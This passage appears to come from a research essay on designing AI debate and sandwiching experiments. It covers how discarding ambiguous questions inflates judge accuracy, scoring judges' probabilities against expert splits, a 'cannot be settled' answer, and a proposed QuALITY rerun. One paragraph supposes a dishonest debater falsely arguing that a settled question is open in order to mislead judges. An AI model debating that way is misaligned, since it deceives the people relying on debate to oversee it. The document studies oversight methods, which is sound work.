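If a team has already discarded its difficult questions, it can draw some of them at random and give experts more time to settle them. Suppose judges got 88% right on 200 kept questions, and then 65% right on 100 discarded ones. With a retention rate of 60%, the estimate for all the candidates is

0.60 × 88 + 0.40 × 65 = 79%.

Its standard error is

√(0.60² × 0.88 × 0.12 / 200 + 0.40² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.024,

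or 2.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 74% to 83%, which is far more useful than a range of 53% to 93%. The same data put the inflation from filtering at nine points, give or take four.

The sample has to be random, and the experts should not know how the judges answered. Otherwise, verification bias could return. Expert time is the main expense. The clinicians who vetted medical questions for *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each. At that rate, having two clinicians review each of 100 questions would take roughly 100 hours in total.

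Some questions will still be open after the extra time. If experts can't settle 30 of the 100, the team can apply the worst-case bounds to those alone. With 65% accuracy on the other 70, overall accuracy would lie between 71% and 83%, before allowing for sampling error.

Nakamura and colleagues combined a random sample with bounds in this way when they revisited a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. Seven language models labelled 4,525 segments of speeches, and the researchers reviewed a random 200, classifying 24 (12%) as ambiguous. They used disagreement among the models to guess which other segments were ambiguous, then corrected for how often such guesses were wrong in the sample. To get the bounds, they gave the ambiguous segments whichever labels made the estimated effect smallest, and then whichever made it largest. Although few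 of the sampled segments were ambiguous, different defensible labels could reverse the sign of an effect.

They advise reviewers to call a text ambiguous when in doubt. Doing so widens the bounds, whereas missing an ambiguous text can make them too narrow. If the labels were used to filter out questions instead, the same caution would remove good questions without anyone noticing the loss.

An audit of the kept questions cannot show what was lost by removing the others. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading context, two annotators checked a sample of 150 released questions, and both approved 149 of them on every criterion. This is good evidence that the released questions are sound, but the sample included none of the questions that were left out.

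*HLE-Verified* gives mixed evidence on whether removing flawed questions inflates scores. Zhai and colleagues repaired 62% of the questions that had failed the first check. On those where they corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, compared with 43% on the whole revised benchmark. The six other models in the results table also did better on the repaired questions than overall, so flawed questions are not always harder once fixed. However, the team used models' answers as supporting evidence during the repairs, which may have favoured answers that models tend to reach. The questions that nobody could repair may also be the hardest.

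### Scoring probabilities against the spread of expert opinion

When experts remain divided, a team can ask the judge for a probability and compare it with the division. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 in favour of answer A. The team draws one expert at random, counts that expert's answer as 1 or 0, and takes the squared difference from the judge's probability. If a share *q* of experts favour A and the judge gives A a probability of *p*, the expected squared error is

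*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term comes from the experts' disagreement, so no judge can avoid it. The second term is zero when the judge's probability equals the experts' split.

| Judge's probability for A | Squared error if the key is simply "A" | Expected squared error against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.27 |

A judge who is almost certain of the keyed answer does well when scored against a single answer key, but does worse than a judge who says 50% when both are scored against the spread of answers.

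The judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues already stated probabilities. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the answer marked correct, minus 0.05 for each extra round. On arguable questions, that rule favours a judge who is confident of the marked answer over one who correctly sees that the question is arguable. Their judgments could be rescored against the split in expert opinion without new debates, but measuring that split takes many experts. If a profession splits 70 to 30, the split among five of its members will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 5 among 100 members.

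The main objection to scoring against expert votes is that the share of experts who choose an answer is not the probability that it is correct. In the 1990s, many doctors believed that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women against heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, reported that combined hormone therapy did not. A judge who had seen how weak the earlier evidence was would have scored badly against the opinions of doctors at the time. Also, if ten experts are each only 70% sure of the same answer, all ten vote for it, and the vote does not record their doubts. Asking experts for probabilities would reveal those doubts, but would not correct a shared mistake.

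Nakamura and colleagues also object that, when a text has several defensible readings, averaging over them creates a new quantity that depends on how the readings are weighted. A score against expert spread is therefore best used to detect overconfidence and should not be reported as accuracy.

The way researchers collect the votes also matters. A 7–3 split among ten experts can mean that seven are sure of A and three are sure of B, or that all ten find both answers reasonable and seven happened to pick A. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate forced choices like the second case from careless errors and from real differences in interpretation. They propose asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their experiment, five commercial language models rated whether text was toxic. The usual way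 of validating such raters selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for several reasonable answers.

### Allowing the answer "cannot be settled"

For a yes-or-no question, Guerdan and colleagues note that a "Maybe" option captures the same information as letting people mark both answers. A sandwiching experiment could similarly give judges a third option, "cannot be settled", alongside the two answers. Experts would decide beforehand which questions the available evidence leaves open. A judge who chose "cannot be settled" would be making a claim about the evidence, and that claim could be wrong, whereas a judge who abstains is reporting their own uncertainty.

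A single accuracy figure would be misleading for a test that mixes settled and open questions. With 100 of each, a judge who always says "cannot be settled" scores 50%, while a judge who never says it but answers 88% of the settled questions correctly scores 44%. A team should therefore report separately how often judges give a definite answer to an open question and how often they call a settled question open.

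The debate format also has to change, because when each of two debaters must defend an answer, neither gains by admitting that the evidence is inadequate. The experimenters could add a third debater to argue that the question is open. But a dishonest debater could then claim that a settled question is open, as tobacco companies did when they insisted that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven. An experiment therefore needs enough settled questions to show whether this tactic misleads judges.

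Some suitable questions already exist. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) began with 300 subjective questions, 200 of which came from a collection of moral scenarios that includes both high-ambiguity and low-ambiguity cases. Good judges should choose "cannot be settled" much more often for the high-ambiguity cases. The 689 uncertain questions from *HLE-Verified* are less suitable. Reviewers left some of them open only because they lacked the right specialist, so a judge who gave a definite answer to one of those could be right.

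### Waiting for the answer

Some questions that divide experts today will have known answers later. Researchers could collect these questions, run the debates now, seal the judges' probabilities and score them once the answers are known. For example, a debate might address whether burglaries will fall further over the next year in districts with a new policing policy than in similar districts without it. The experts' disagreement shows that the question is contestable, but the burglary figures determine the answer key, not the experts' votes.

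When choosing topics for their technology debates, Carro and colleagues found that the subjects people feel strongly about often have no objective answer. Asking for forecasts about such subjects would also ease this problem, because the outcome provides one.

The disadvantage is the delay, which could be years for a medical trial. Researchers can avoid it by using disputes that have already been resolved, but a recent model may have learned the outcome in training, and judges may remember it. An older model would not have learned the outcome, but it would be a weaker debater than current models.

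The eventual answer may also be narrower than the original question. After the 2002 hormone trial, for example, specialists kept arguing about women who start treatment soon after menopause. Moral questions and questions of interpretation may never resolve. A team that scores only the questions resolved by its deadline is again filtering for clarity, just at a later stage, so it should report how many questions are still open and give bounds for them.

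### Making experts agree is not enough

A team might instead rewrite a disputed question until everyone agrees on the answer. "Did the policing policy reduce burglaries?" could become "Did recorded burglaries fall in the year after the policy began?" Experts will agree on the answer to the second question, but it leaves out whether the policy caused any fall.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer instructions bring language-model raters closer to people. Five models scored texts against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The researchers found the criteria on which the models disagreed most and had one of the models rewrite them without using any human ratings. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the models (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Their agreement with expert raters did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037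 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting model may have chosen one reading of an unclear criterion, which the raters then shared but the experts did not. They did not test for equivalence, so agreement with experts may have risen or fallen slightly. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

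Clearer instructions can still be worth writing. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, rewritten coding rules raised agreement among the doctoral students and between the students and most of the recent models. But the students were the paper's authors and had written the rules themselves. Lay participants who used the new rules agreed more with one another, but their agreement with the students rose by 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). That comparison covered only 20 texts.

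Zhai and colleagues counted a question as repairable only if fixing it would not substantially change what it was meant to test. A team that rewrites disputed questions could adopt the same rule and publish both the original and rewritten versions.

### A test with QuALITY

Researchers could measure over-cleaning directly by rerunning a QuALITY debate study on the questions that failed only its strictest clarity rules. Most careful readers answered each of these questions correctly and called it clear, but at least one chose another answer or objected to the wording.

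For the training and development sets, Pang and colleagues have already made public every reader's answer and judgment of whether the question was clear, along with the answers of the readers who had a time limit. The files distinguish readers who thought two options were equally correct from readers who found the question unclear.

The two sets contain 1,929 HARD questions about Gutenberg stories, and at least 691 of them met all of Khan and colleagues' conditions. If readers objected independently at the published rate, about 480 of the 1,929 would have at least one objection to their clarity. Some of those fail other conditions too, but a few hundred usable questions is a reasonable guess. The experiment could run as follows:

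1. Select the questions that meet Khan and colleagues' other three conditions, which concern the timed readers, the context rating and the writer's own answer.
2. Divide them into those that also pass both unanimity rules and those that fail at least one. Draw 200 from each group, with the same proportion from the training set in both, because training questions had fewer readers who could object.
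3. Ask five new readers to study each story and mark every answer they consider defensible. Don't pay them for agreeing with the majority, as QuALITY did.
4. Run debates and consultancies on all 400 questions, with the story hidden and the quotations verified. Judges should state probabilities, should not know which group a question belongs to, and should see only one question per story.
5. Report accuracy for each group and method, first against the original key and then on the questions for which the new readers agree on one answer.

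The new readings would be affordable. Pang and colleagues paid an average of $14.63, including bonuses, for reading one story and answering 20 questions about it. The two sets contain 204 Gutenberg stories, so five readings of each would cost about $15,000 at that rate, plus the cost of the debates and consultancies.

If judges do equally well on both groups, the two unanimity rules did not inflate accuracy in this setting. If they do worse on the second group even where the new readers agree on one answer, that would mean the rules had removed questions that were harder to judge but still had answers. If they do worse only where the new readers also disagree, that would suggest an error in the answer key or real ambiguity, and the judges' probabilities would show whether they had noticed the problem.

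With one debate judgement on each question, the margin of error on the gap between groups would be 7 or 8 points. The margin on any change in debate's lead over consultancy would be about 11 points, so a firm conclusion about rankings would need several times as many judgements. The experiment also could not cover the 883 questions that failed QuALITY's original majority rules, because they are not in the public files.
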